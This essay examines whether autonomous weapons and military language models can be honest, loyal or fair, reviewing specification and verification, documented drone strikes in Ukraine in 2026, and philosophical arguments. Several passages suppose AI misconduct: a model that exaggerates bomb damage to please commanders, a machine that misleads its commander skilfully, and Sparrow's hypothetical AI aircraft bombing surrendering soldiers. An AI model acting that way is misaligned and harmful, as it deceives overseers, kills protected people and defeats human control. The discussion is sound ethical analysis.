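# Specifying and verifying honesty, loyalty and fairness in autonomous military systems

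## What the three traits mean in soldiers, and what a combat robot is

An autonomous military system is a military machine or program that carries out some tasks, from holding a course to selecting and attacking a target, without a human decision at each step. A combat robot is such a system with a body and a weapon; in 2026 the typical example is a small drone with an explosive charge and an onboard computer. Armed forces expect their soldiers to be loyal, honest and fair, and people now apply the same words to military machines. Some writers hold that a machine cannot have such traits. Others treat a trait as a function that engineers can build, and a third group would specify lawful conduct rather than character.

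### Loyalty, honesty and fairness in soldiers

Military ethics usually treats traits such as honesty, loyalty and fairness as virtues. In *Military Ethics and Virtues* (2011), Peter Olsthoorn describes a virtue as a character trait worth having, acquired mainly through training and practice. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who called a virtue a disposition of character and held that it also requires the right motive. For Aristotle, someone who acts bravely for money or to escape punishment does not count as courageous.

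A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have never arisen. A glass is fragile even if nobody has dropped it, and a soldier can be honest before ever having a reason to lie. Calling loyalty, honesty or fairness a "trait" can mean only that it is a disposition, which leaves open whether Aristotle was right about motive.

The British Army's booklet of values and standards (2026) lists courage, discipline, respect for others, integrity, loyalty and selfless commitment. The U.S. Army lists loyalty, duty, respect, selfless service, honor, integrity and personal courage. Loyalty is the only one of the three traits with its own entry in either list. Both armies put honesty under integrity, and parts of fairness appear under respect, discipline and loyalty.

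John Kleinig, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*, defines loyalty as a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even if this may require sacrifice, so as to secure, or at least not endanger, the interests of the person or group concerned. The attachment need not be a worthy one, so a criminal gang can have loyal members. On this account, conduct is a better test of loyalty than intensity of feeling, because a loyal person stays even when staying is to their disadvantage. The legal scholar George Fletcher offers a sharper test, in which A is loyal to B if A would refuse to follow a rival, C, who tried to draw A away. Kleinig accepts this as one test among others but denies that loyalty always involves a rival. For example, someone who gets up at two in the morning to fetch a friend whose car has broken down is loyal even though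 no rival is involved.

Both tests concern what A *would* do, so observing A only in uneventful conditions reveals little about whether it meets them. The definition also uses the word "valued", and philosophers disagree about whether a machine that values nothing could satisfy it. Fletcher's remark about dogs illustrates the difficulty. A guard dog that a burglar distracts with a steak is badly trained, but it has not betrayed its owner.

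Loyalty holds a unit together under pressure. The British Army wants leaders to represent their subordinates' interests and deal with their complaints thoroughly, and subordinates to stand by their leaders, peers and team. It calls covering up wrongdoing "misplaced loyalty", which may be a serious crime and may lead to deaths. The U.S. Army says its soldiers owe allegiance to the Constitution, the Army, their unit and other soldiers.

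Honesty in the full sense has three parts that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish: not lying, not misleading people with true statements, and volunteering what they need to know. Suppose a guard fires at night and hits a farmer's lorry. If the guard tells the duty officer that nobody fired, that is a lie, an assertion the speaker believes to be false. If the guard reports a shot at "a vehicle approaching the gate" and hopes the officer will picture an armed one, every word is true but the officer forms a false belief. If the guard keeps quiet because nobody asked, the guard has said nothing false, but the officer lacks information that matters.

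The U.S. Army requires soldiers to "do and say nothing that deceives others", which rules out both lying and misleading. The British Army couples honesty with openness, which is closer to the duty to volunteer information, and calls both essential to trust and to the working of the chain of command. They matter in practice because British doctrine rests on mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and leaves much of the method to subordinates. A commander who cannot see the ground therefore depends on what subordinates report. Kleinig contrasts honesty, which people owe to everyone, with loyalty, which they owe only to some. The first claim is harder to apply to armies, which routinely deceive their enemies.

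Fairness is the least neatly defined of the three traits. One part of it is impartial treatment, which means that a soldier does not treat people differently because of irrelevant features such as religion or ethnicity. The British Army includes this in respect for others, and extends the duty of respect to prisoners, civilians, the wounded and the dead. An impartial soldier treats people in similar positions alike, but does not have to treat everyone the same. For example, the law of war (the international rules on conduct in armed conflict) distinguishes combatants from civilians.

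A second part of fairness is applying rules evenly. The British Army wants rules enforced "without delay, fear or favour" and warns that selective discipline undermines trust. The same applies to rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force. Soldiers who follow them in one village but not in the next are unfair, even if each shot was lawful.

Fairness also covers how burdens are shared. Within a unit this is an everyday matter, and the U.S. Army treats it as part of loyalty, which a soldier shows by "doing your share". Sharing burdens fairly between soldiers and outsiders is much harder. Olsthoorn argues that the traditional military virtues, as most armed forces interpret them, mainly benefit colleagues and the organisation, and that the stress on group loyalty sometimes leads forces to reduce the risks to their own soldiers at the expense of the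 local population. A soldier can therefore be scrupulously fair within the platoon and still help to shift danger onto villagers. There are also several measures of fairness, which can give conflicting results.

### From a trait to a requirement

An engineer has to describe a trait in terms of what somebody can observe and record. *What is Virtue Ethics and why is it important?*, a discussion card for British defence teams that develop AI, raises a doubt about this approach. If developers define virtue by observable outcomes, they may build a system that only simulates virtue by matching those outcomes, and it is unclear whether the difference matters.

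A specification states required behaviour precisely enough to decide, in any case, whether the system meets it. For example, a sentry robot, a gun with cameras that guards the gate of a base, might be required to report every shot it fires. "The robot shall be honest about its fire" is too vague to be a specification. A precise version would require the robot to send the command post a message with the time and bearing within two seconds of each shot. Anyone with the gun's firing record and the message log could then compare them to check whether the robot complied.

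Verification means showing, by proof, testing or inspection, that a system meets its specification. To verify that a robot reports every shot it fires, engineers could inspect the circuits and confirm that a firing signal can reach the gun only through the unit that writes the report. They could also fire ten thousand rounds on a range and compare the number of reports with the number of spent cartridges, or prove mathematically that no path through the program leads to a shot without a report. A range test covers only the cases that somebody tried, whereas a robot with the disposition to report would also report shots fired under jamming or just after a power failure, and shots that hit a friendly patrol.

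Validation means showing that the specification captures what people wanted, and the sentry's specification captures it poorly. A robot that reports shots all night, whether or not it fires, meets the requirement because nothing in it forbids a false report. The engineers can add a clause forbidding reports without a shot, but the duty officer will still learn nothing about the farmer's lorry, since neither clause requires the robot to report what the bullet hit. If jamming prevents the robot from reporting within two seconds, somebody must also decide whether it should hold its fire or shoot and report later. That decision depends on what commanders want, which firing tests cannot determine.

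### Three kinds of system

According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. This definition excludes remotely piloted drones, even if software helps steer them, and systems that track targets or recommend attacks but leave the decision to fire to an operator. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses almost the same wording, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

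These definitions turn on who makes the decision. For loyalty, honesty and fairness it matters just as much where a system's behaviour comes from.

People write the rules for a fixed-rule weapon. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares the readings with a target profile that its makers set in advance. The crudest example is a mine that explodes under a certain weight. An engineer can read the rules, however terrible they are, including those that determine what the weapon reports about itself.

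A weapon with learned perception contains a neural network, a program that learns from examples to recognise objects such as tanks, without anyone writing a rule for identifying them. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight of one such weapon, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1 drone, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. Its network had learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. A pilot flew the drone by hand, selected a car on a dirt road and waited for a red flash on the monitor, which meant the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for at most the last 500 metres.

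A robot that relies on learned perception can send false reports even though nobody programmed it to deceive. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank, for example, may transmit "tank destroyed" after hitting it. Learned perception also makes tests less conclusive. Most such systems are static, meaning they stop learning before deployment, but some can keep learning in the field. Ayeza Areej points out in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire) that certification establishes only that a system meets certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time. If the system keeps changing, the certificate no longer describes it. An enemy can also use camouflage or electronic warfare to feed a system misleading data.

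The remaining kind is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to reply in writing to instructions in ordinary language. In a headquarters it might summarise reports, propose a list of targets or turn an officer's intention into orders for a group of drones. It may never operate a weapon, but it produces open-ended statements and recommendations, so it can mislead an officer in all the ways the guard at the gate could. Comparing a firing record with a message log is therefore no longer enough to check its honesty. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, called the drones "just sort of calculators" and told NPR that their software is very different from the AI behind Claude, a well-known language model.

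### What was in use by late 2026

Learned perception had become common in Ukraine, usually in a form called last-mile autonomy. The Austrian newspaper Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld* explains that the pilot marks an object on the video image, the computer fixes on the selected pixels, and the drone homes in even if the satellite signal or the radio link fails. Both sides use it routinely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found that such guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. In September Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January and that a human decides whether to use the technology.

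"Unmanned" is a much broader term than "autonomous" because it includes machines that people control remotely. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but CSIS found that people had steered the ground robots by remote control in an all-robot assault in December 2024.

Elsewhere the machines mostly made recommendations or flew under a pilot's direction. Journalists have reported that Israeli programs called Lavender and The Gospel rank targets for human approval; the Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. AI-assisted systems helped American forces keep up the pace of their strikes on Iran in early 2026, when US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The US Air Force received its first two uncrewed jets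 for experiments alongside crewed fighters and calls them semi-autonomous. The Hindustan Times reports that the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their language models, and that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to allow two uses, one of them fully autonomous weapons.

The evidence for the use of weapons that select their own targets is uneven. The best-documented case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times investigated the strike, and the Hindustan Times summarises the findings. Operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres behind the front, with no radio link back. The software in one drone selected an object to hit, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three civilians. The evidence comes from the wreckage, which contained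 cameras and a cheap Nvidia computer but no antenna for reaching an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so specialists could read what its makers had trained the software to attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The people who examined the wreckage were Ukrainian, and so party to the war, but such physical evidence is hard to dismiss.

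The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is much weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a drone company, told New Scientist in June 2026 that about two years before, near Bakhmut, Ukrainian forces had released ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode to find and attack whatever they detected in a set area. He said piloted drones that flew over afterwards found a couple of soldiers and one truck. The Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* adds that nobody has released video or other direct evidence, and that the test was not repeated because Ukrainian rules in effect forbid AI to make the final decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the deaths as fact, though a drone maker's word is weak evidence for them. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*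 (2026) claims that Hornet drones struck supply routes around Mariupol in June without human intervention. That claim is even weaker, and it conflicts with the Ukrainian forces' stated principle that a human gives the order to attack, although Krone notes that no Ukrainian law lays down this principle.

Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Bondar has also said drone autonomy falls short of its promise. This is compatible with the Zaporizhzhia finding, because software that recognises one class of object can pick out a propane tank and still be far from able to fight unaided. Policy may move faster than the technology. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets.

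A drone that follows a pilot's choice of target and one that selects its own can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in what the operator did before launch. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could tell which kind they were examining only because the computer survived and its memory was readable.

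## The case that machines cannot have these traits

On the most sceptical view of military machines, calling a robot loyal, honest or fair is only a figure of speech. Soldiers often talk about simpler equipment in the same way. They call a rifle that never jams faithful, or say that a sticking fuel gauge is lying, without believing that the rifle cares about its owner or that the gauge wants to deceive. A robot is far more complicated than a rifle, but on this view the added complexity does not make such words literally true.

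Most of the reasoning behind this view comes from the debate about whether armies may use autonomous weapons at all. Philosophers' arguments in that debate about what machines lack also bear on whether machines can have these traits. Their conclusions about banning weapons are a separate matter, since armies may lawfully fire artillery shells, which have no character either.

### The right reasons

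Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object even to a weapon that chooses its targets as well as a good soldier would, because it could not choose them for the right reasons. Adapted to traits, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone is honest, loyal or fair only if they act for the right reasons, for example by telling the truth because they owe it to the listener.
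2. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Machines have no beliefs, desires or consciousness.
4. Therefore machines cannot be honest, loyal or fair.

Premise 1 is Aristotle's requirement about motive. Purves and colleagues support it with the case of a racist soldier who hates an ethnic group, welcomes a just war as a chance to kill its members, and then attacks only lawful targets. Hardly anyone would call this soldier fair, even though his conduct is faultless. They also compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopath, whom moral reasons do not move. A few sociopaths will always get into an army, but a government that deliberately recruited many of them would be doing something worse than failing to screen them out.

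Premise 2 is more open to dispute. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, call it the most plausible account of acting for a reason. But someone who thinks a belief is any internal state that guides behaviour the way beliefs do will not accept that consciousness is necessary.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that machines cannot exercise moral judgement. John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), reconstructs their argument in two premises: a machine can exercise moral judgement only if somebody can codify that judgement as a complete list of principles, and nobody can. The philosopher John McDowell had earlier defended the second premise, arguing that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, applying it mechanically will look wrong in some cases. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016),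 adds that telling murder from lawful killing requires understanding intention, rights and legitimacy, and that rules for sorting the cases would still leave out why murder is a great evil.

Danaher answers that machine learning gets around the first premise, because a program can infer patterns from many examples without anyone writing the principles down. This answer is stronger than it was in 2015, now that drones and language models both learn from examples. But it does not address the right-reasons argument, because a program that has learned to give the same verdicts as a good judge may still give them for no reason of its own.

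A more damaging reply is based on how people apply these words to soldiers. An officer who has received accurate reports from a sergeant for two years may call the sergeant honest without knowing whether the sergeant values truth, fears a court martial or lacks the imagination to lie. If a record of accurate reports is enough to call the sergeant honest, it is not obvious why calling a robot honest should require more.

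Defenders of premise 1 can say that the officer was presuming a decent motive. If the officer learned that the sergeant was accurate only because the sergeant believed the officer had a second source for everything, the officer would probably no longer call the sergeant honest, only careful. So people credit soldiers with honesty even when they don't know their motives, but they still consider motives relevant.

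But part of what the officer has learned is about future conduct, namely that the sergeant will start lying once the second source disappears. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether motives matter in themselves or only as evidence of what somebody would do in untried conditions. If they matter only as evidence, a machine that would report accurately in all those conditions lacks nothing that honesty requires, and the premise is false. The racist soldier is a good test because most people would still not call this soldier fair, even if we stipulate that the soldier will never break a rule. The intuition is weaker for honesty, since someone who tells the truth out of habit, and always would, seems honest enough.

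If a machine cannot act for the right reasons, it cannot act for the wrong ones either, as Skerker and colleagues concede. Garry Young builds on this in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022). Real soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, so Young would rather deploy a weapon that cannot act for bad ones. Danaher uses invented numbers to pose a similar choice, between a soldier of sound judgement who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time and a machine with no moral reasons that does so 5 percent of the time. One can prefer the machine and still deny that it has a character. But anyone who says a robot cannot be honest because it has no beliefs must also say that it cannot lie. On that view, a drone that transmits "tank destroyed" after hitting a tractor is faulty rather than dishonest, and so is a language model that misleads an officer,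 however skilfully.

### Nothing to lose

A second argument applies mainly to loyalty and builds on John Kleinig's definition of it:

1. To be loyal is to value an attachment and to be willing to bear a cost for it.
2. Only something to which things matter can value an attachment or bear a cost.
3. Nothing matters to a machine.
4. Therefore a machine cannot be loyal.

Kleinig's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expands on premise 1. One test of loyalty is how much somebody will sacrifice for a friend or a country. Loyal people also tie their own fortunes to those of the group, so they feel pride or shame at what it does. A drone that flies into a tank makes no sacrifice, even though the act resembles a soldier giving up their life, because the drone has no plans for its future. The loss falls on whoever paid for it.

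For premise 3, *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), by three researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, borrows the computer scientist Drew McDermott's point that a robot might make an informed choice between right and wrong without caring about either. The paper asks the reader to imagine a man, John, who understands the difference between right and wrong and has a spotless record, but is incapable of caring about anything. People would worry about John being at large, and if he began to show concern, they would want to know whether he was pretending.

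An engineer might object that a robot can suffer losses of a sort. A program can give weight to keeping the robot intact and more weight to protecting the patrol, so that the robot gives up something it would otherwise preserve. The two sides disagree about whether this is a loss *to the robot*, and adding more weights to the program will not settle that. Organisations are a harder case for the sceptic. Kleinig allows that people attribute loyalty to them, and a regiment that gives up money and reputation to stand by a wounded veteran has no feelings of its own. The sceptic can reply that a regiment consists of people who mind losing both. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the loyal party need not be the one that feels the loss.

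Premise 1 is well founded for loyalty but doubtful for the other traits. People can often tell the truth without giving anything up, and a referee with no stake in the match is better placed to be fair, if anything. Having nothing to lose also removes a common motive for treachery. Kleinig observes that where no rival is involved, the temptation to disloyalty usually comes from self-interest. Nobody can bribe a machine that has no interests of its own, although someone may be able to reprogram it.

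### Blame and punishment

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The machine does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

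The programmers are poor candidates if they warned of the risk and took proper care, since a machine that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer looks more promising, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that fall wide. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be taking the blame for somebody else's choice. That leaves the machine, and here Sparrow's reasoning bears directly on traits. With one premise added at the start, it becomes an argument against machine character:

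1. Only an agent whom others can hold responsible can be honest, loyal or fair.
2. Others can hold an agent responsible only if they could punish or reward it.
3. Punishment requires an agent that can suffer, in a way that would move other people to sympathy or remorse.
4. No machine can suffer in that way.
5. Therefore no machine can be honest, loyal or fair.

Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it, and argues that none of these is punishment unless the robot suffers. The suffering must be real enough that people who found they had punished an innocent robot would feel they owed it recompense. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard, and points out that one that did would defeat its purpose. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but destroying a robot that could suffer in this way would matter morally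 as a soldier's death does.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, Zac Cogley disputes premises 2 and 3. Any robot that works among people will make mistakes, so it will need a way of correcting itself when people criticise it. Cogley calls the state that would do this "machine guilt". This state, which need not be painful, would represent that the robot has done wrong and how seriously, and would cause the robot to reassess similar actions in future. Blame serves partly to mark an act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong, and Cogley argues that a robot with machine guilt could deserve blame on both counts.

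Cogley concedes that punishment in the strict sense must harm somebody, and therefore uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Punishment* could serve the usual purposes of punishing people, including deterring others, restoring trust, condemning the act and teaching the offender. If people still feel that something is missing because the robot did not suffer, Cogley thinks they should ask whether they simply enjoy hurting wrongdoers.

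This is a good reply to the claim that only a creature that suffers can answer for what it does, but it is a less convincing defence of punishing robots. Cogley admits that engineers could build a robot that revised its assessments as soon as somebody told it that it had done wrong. Such a robot would need only correction, not punishment, and mechanics already correct machines. Cogley's robots are also hypothetical. A drone with last-mile guidance has nothing like machine guilt, and Cogley does not claim that it does. Cogley cites an experiment in which a robot named Robovie wrongly denied people a win in a game, and 65 percent of them held it accountable to some degree. This is evidence that people will blame robots, but not that robots deserve blame.

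St Amant and colleagues raise a further difficulty. A robot sought by investigators might tell them that it is an exact copy of the one they want, or that its software has been updated since the incident. If the army then corrects every copy, it is in effect blaming most of them for what they would have done, not for anything they did. Copying complicates blame, but it is almost an advantage for attributing traits, because if one sentry robot has a disposition to report its shots, every sentry with the same hardware and software has it too.

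Others have argued that people can fill the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high enough standing could accept a "blank check" of responsibility in advance. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that the existing ethics of war can settle who is to blame. If either is right, Sparrow's case against using the weapons is seriously weakened, but the machine itself is still not responsible, so the argument that it cannot have these traits is unaffected.

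The argument's weak point is premise 1, and Sparrow unintentionally supplies the counterexample. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers to explain how something could be too independent for its commander to be responsible for what it does, yet not be responsible itself. Child soldiers make real decisions but do not grasp their full moral meaning. Children of that age can be honest or dishonest, loyal to their friends, and scrupulously fair about sharing food. Perhaps they have these traits only in an immature form, as people on the way to becoming responsible adults. Even so, these are ordinary cases of having a trait without being fit for punishment, which the argument rules out.

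### Respect for the person killed

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's account of the ethics of war, on which soldiers must treat even the people they kill as persons. The argument is about killing, but it touches fairness because the British Army, among others, places impartial treatment under respect:

1. Treating people fairly in war includes respecting them as persons, even when killing them.
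2. Respect of this kind is a relationship between agents, in which the one who kills recognises the other as a person.
3. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person.
4. Therefore a machine that decides to kill somebody cannot treat that person fairly.

Sparrow recognizes that this argument treats the robot as the killer, when one could equally regard it as a tool an officer uses to kill. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer and the target. The officer may not know who the target is, but the same is true of someone who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or lays a mine.

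Sparrow adds a second argument that holds even if the robot is only a tool. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses. Opinion surveys have found strong hostility to letting robots kill, and Sparrow takes this to mean that sending a robot to kill expresses contempt for the value of a human life. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case much weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but considers it strong enough to justify a treaty against them.

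Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), call the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Skerker and colleagues add that poison gas and napalm are cruel to their victims in a way that a robot's bullet is not, and that survey results need critical examination before they can support a moral conclusion. They nevertheless try to defend part of Sparrow's idea. On their account, soldiers give up the right not to be attacked only in favour of opponents who can weigh moral considerations and understand what a human life is worth. A machine with no projects of its own and no sense of its mortality cannot understand that worth, so an officer who sends one breaks the agreement between soldiers.

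That version explains better than Sparrow's why a soldier might object to being killed by a machine in particular. But the officer is the one who breaks the bargain. If the robot is a tool, the disrespect comes from whoever sends it, so the argument identifies a fault in human conduct rather than a trait the machine lacks. Michael Robillard takes this objection further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, arguing that Sparrow and Purves's group both rely on an incoherent picture of a machine that makes genuine decisions yet is not responsible for them. The respect argument also doesn't apply to machines that do not kill, such as a language model in a headquarters.

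### If a machine had interests or feelings

Of these arguments, the cost argument would fail first, as soon as a machine had interests that events could harm, whether or not it felt anything. The punishment argument would fail only if a machine could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow accepts that such a machine could be responsible for its acts.

If the machine had real beliefs and desires, the third premise of the right-reasons argument would be false, but honesty would only be possible, not guaranteed. The machine could also have bad motives, so commanders would have to ask the same questions about it that they ask about the sergeant. Young's case for preferring machines would also fail.

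Giving a machine feelings would do little to answer the respect argument, because a dog has feelings but cannot respect anyone as a person. The machine would also have to understand what it was taking from the person it killed. Even then, the argument from convention would remain for as long as most people regarded being killed by a robot as an insult.

### Reliance without trust

On the sceptical view, commanders may still rely on a robot, but it has no character for them to trust. Relying on something means planning on it to behave in a certain way, as a pilot relies on an altimeter. Trusting a person means also expecting them to be motivated by what they owe you, which is why people feel betrayed when someone breaks their trust but not when an altimeter breaks.

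In Cogley's summary, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller say such reliance requires a weapon to put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and at as little risk as is technically feasible. They compare the robot to a bridge. If engineers rightly build a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years and a worse storm destroys it, nobody is to blame. Cogley accepts this standard for present weapons but not for a future machine with human-level autonomy. An army could not excuse a soldier's war crime by pointing out that the battalion had better training than the last one.

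Reliance is also narrower than trust. An officer who has found a sergeant accurate about ammunition will tend to believe the sergeant about a farmer's lorry too, assuming that the same trait lies behind both reports. On the sceptic's view, a sentry robot has no such trait, so a thousand correct ammunition counts are no evidence that its casualty reports are accurate unless an engineer can show that the same mechanism produces both.

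## The case that a trait is a function a machine can have

Suppose an engineer shows that one mechanism in a sentry robot produces both its ammunition counts and its casualty reports, and that the mechanism reports the facts accurately whatever the subject. A sceptic would grant that officers may now rely on the casualty reports but still deny that the robot is honest. A functionalist would say that the engineer has found the robot's honesty. Functionalism about a thing defines it by what it does rather than what it is made of. A clock is anything that keeps and shows the time, whether it contains a spring or a quartz crystal. For a functionalist, an honest agent is anything with a firm enough tendency to tell the truth, avoid misleading people and volunteer what they need to know.

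### What trait words are for

The argument for this view starts from what people use trait words for. The philosopher Mark Alfano lists nine conditions at the core of virtue ethics, and *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) gives four of them as reasons to want virtuous robots. A virtue is stable, so whoever has it today will normally have it next month. It is also consistent across most contexts, and it helps people explain and predict what its owner does. The paper suggests that people might find such a robot easier to understand than one that follows duties or calculates consequences. An officer who calls a sergeant honest wants much the same four properties, and a machine could apparently have them without feeling anything.

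Functionalists can also answer the case of the racist soldier who attacks only lawful targets. Hatred affects what else this soldier is disposed to do, such as volunteering for a war against the hated group but not for another war, or welcoming looser rules of engagement. These differences may explain why people refuse to call the soldier fair. To show that motive matters in itself, the sceptic has to remove every such difference, in conversation as well as in combat, until only a private feeling of satisfaction remains. By then the intuition that the soldier is unfair is much less clear. But this answer also raises the standard for machines. Attacking only lawful targets is one narrow kind of conduct, and a drone would have to act fairly in many other kinds to be fair in the way a person is.

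Some philosophers make the broader claim that a machine could be a moral agent without an inner life. Semler (2025) argues that the core capacities for moral agency do not require consciousness, and *Do others mind?* denies that moral agency requires internal mental states at all. A functionalist about traits does not need to show that a machine can be a moral agent, since even a child can be honest.

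### Functional morality

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy's research office, distinguishes operational from functional morality, drawing on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. A robot is operationally moral if its designers could work out every option it would face and program a suitable response to each. The sentry that must report each shot within two seconds is an example. It never has to decide which rule applies or which of two conflicting rules matters more, and the people who design and deploy it entirely determine its conduct.

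A functionally moral machine can itself assess and respond to moral considerations. Lin and colleagues think sophisticated robots will need this ability because designers cannot anticipate everything that happens in a complex environment, and people use machines in settings they were not designed for. Engineers also cannot always predict how a complicated system will respond to new inputs. A jammed sentry that has to choose between holding its fire and shooting without a report is already close to the limit of operational morality.

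Functional morality is an ability, however, while a trait is a tendency to act in a certain way. A confidence trickster is often very good at working out what an honest person would say. Similarly, a machine that can recognise a misleading report may use that ability either to avoid misleading its commander or to mislead them more skilfully. The functionalist must therefore also require that the machine regularly act on what it recognises, and give some account of what it ought to do.

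### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offer such an account. They reject Annette Baier's view that trustworthy people keep their commitments out of goodwill, and Nancy Potter's view that trustworthiness is a virtue of character. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and learning that it has no will or character would not settle the question. Katherine Hawley's account requires no particular motive, only the avoidance of unfulfilled commitments. But on that account, a self-driving car that refused every destination would be trustworthy, since it would have no commitments to break.

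Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. An agent is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if its disposition to fulfil its obligations to do that task is as strong as possible, and the closer it comes to that maximum, the more trustworthy it is. It is trustworthy without qualification if it comes close enough on all the tasks that matter in the context. A sentry robot could therefore be trustworthy enough for a quartermaster who needs to know how much ammunition is left, but not for an officer who has to decide whether to send medics.

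A machine gets its obligations from its functions, which can have two sources. A design function is what the designer intended a thing to do. A thing has an etiological function if earlier things of its type did something useful and this helps explain why the type still exists. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive. A knife has both kinds of function, since its maker meant it to cut and earlier knives cut well. If the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. Their example is a program for diagnosing cancer whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as designed, but it is less trustworthy than a normal program, since people keep using diagnostic programs because they recognise tumours.

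This result is useful for military equipment because a contractor cannot make a robot trustworthy by writing a specification that is easy to meet. If armies keep sentries because sentries warn them of danger, then a robot sentry that misses obvious intruders is malfunctioning, even if it meets its contract.

The appeal to history may also make a fault count as a function. Suppose a headquarters buys a language model to assess bomb damage, and the model tends to exaggerate. Commanders like the results and are promoted because of them, so the army orders more copies. Exaggeration has benefited the model's users and helps to explain why the model is still in service. Simion and Kelp's definition therefore seems to make exaggeration one of the model's functions, and that function would take priority over the designer's intention that it report accurately. They could reply that the relevant benefit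 is the army's, or that the model belongs to the wider type "damage assessor", which armies keep for its accuracy. Either reply requires somebody to decide whose benefit counts or how broadly to define the type, which cannot be determined from the history alone.

Sceptics will also think that the account counts too many things as trustworthy or untrustworthy. An altimeter has a function, so a broken altimeter fails to meet its obligations and is untrustworthy, although nobody feels betrayed by it. Simion and Kelp can accept this, because they do not treat betrayal as the mark of trust. Their account still distinguishes trustworthiness from regularity, since someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer but has no obligation to keep coming. The account does not specify what honesty, loyalty or fairness requires, and engineers have proposed two ways of building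 those requirements into a machine.

### Habits learned from cases

The philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean want machines to acquire character roughly as Aristotle thought people do, through practice rather than by memorising rules. In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean call their position "moral dispositional functionalism". The machine receives data on how people behave and looks for moral patterns in them. Muntean and Howard (2016), in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, describe the procedure:

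1. Designers collect data that describe typical human behaviour, together with a set of dispositional traits.
2. The machine learns from these to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral.
3. In a new situation, it predicts a behaviour consistent with the examples it has learned from.

Muntean and Howard propose to train the machine, a neural network, by neuroevolution, which imitates natural selection. A computer generates many networks, scores them on the task, combines and alters the best ones to make a new generation, and repeats the process. The resulting habit is a pattern spread across the network's connections and is not written in any line of the program.

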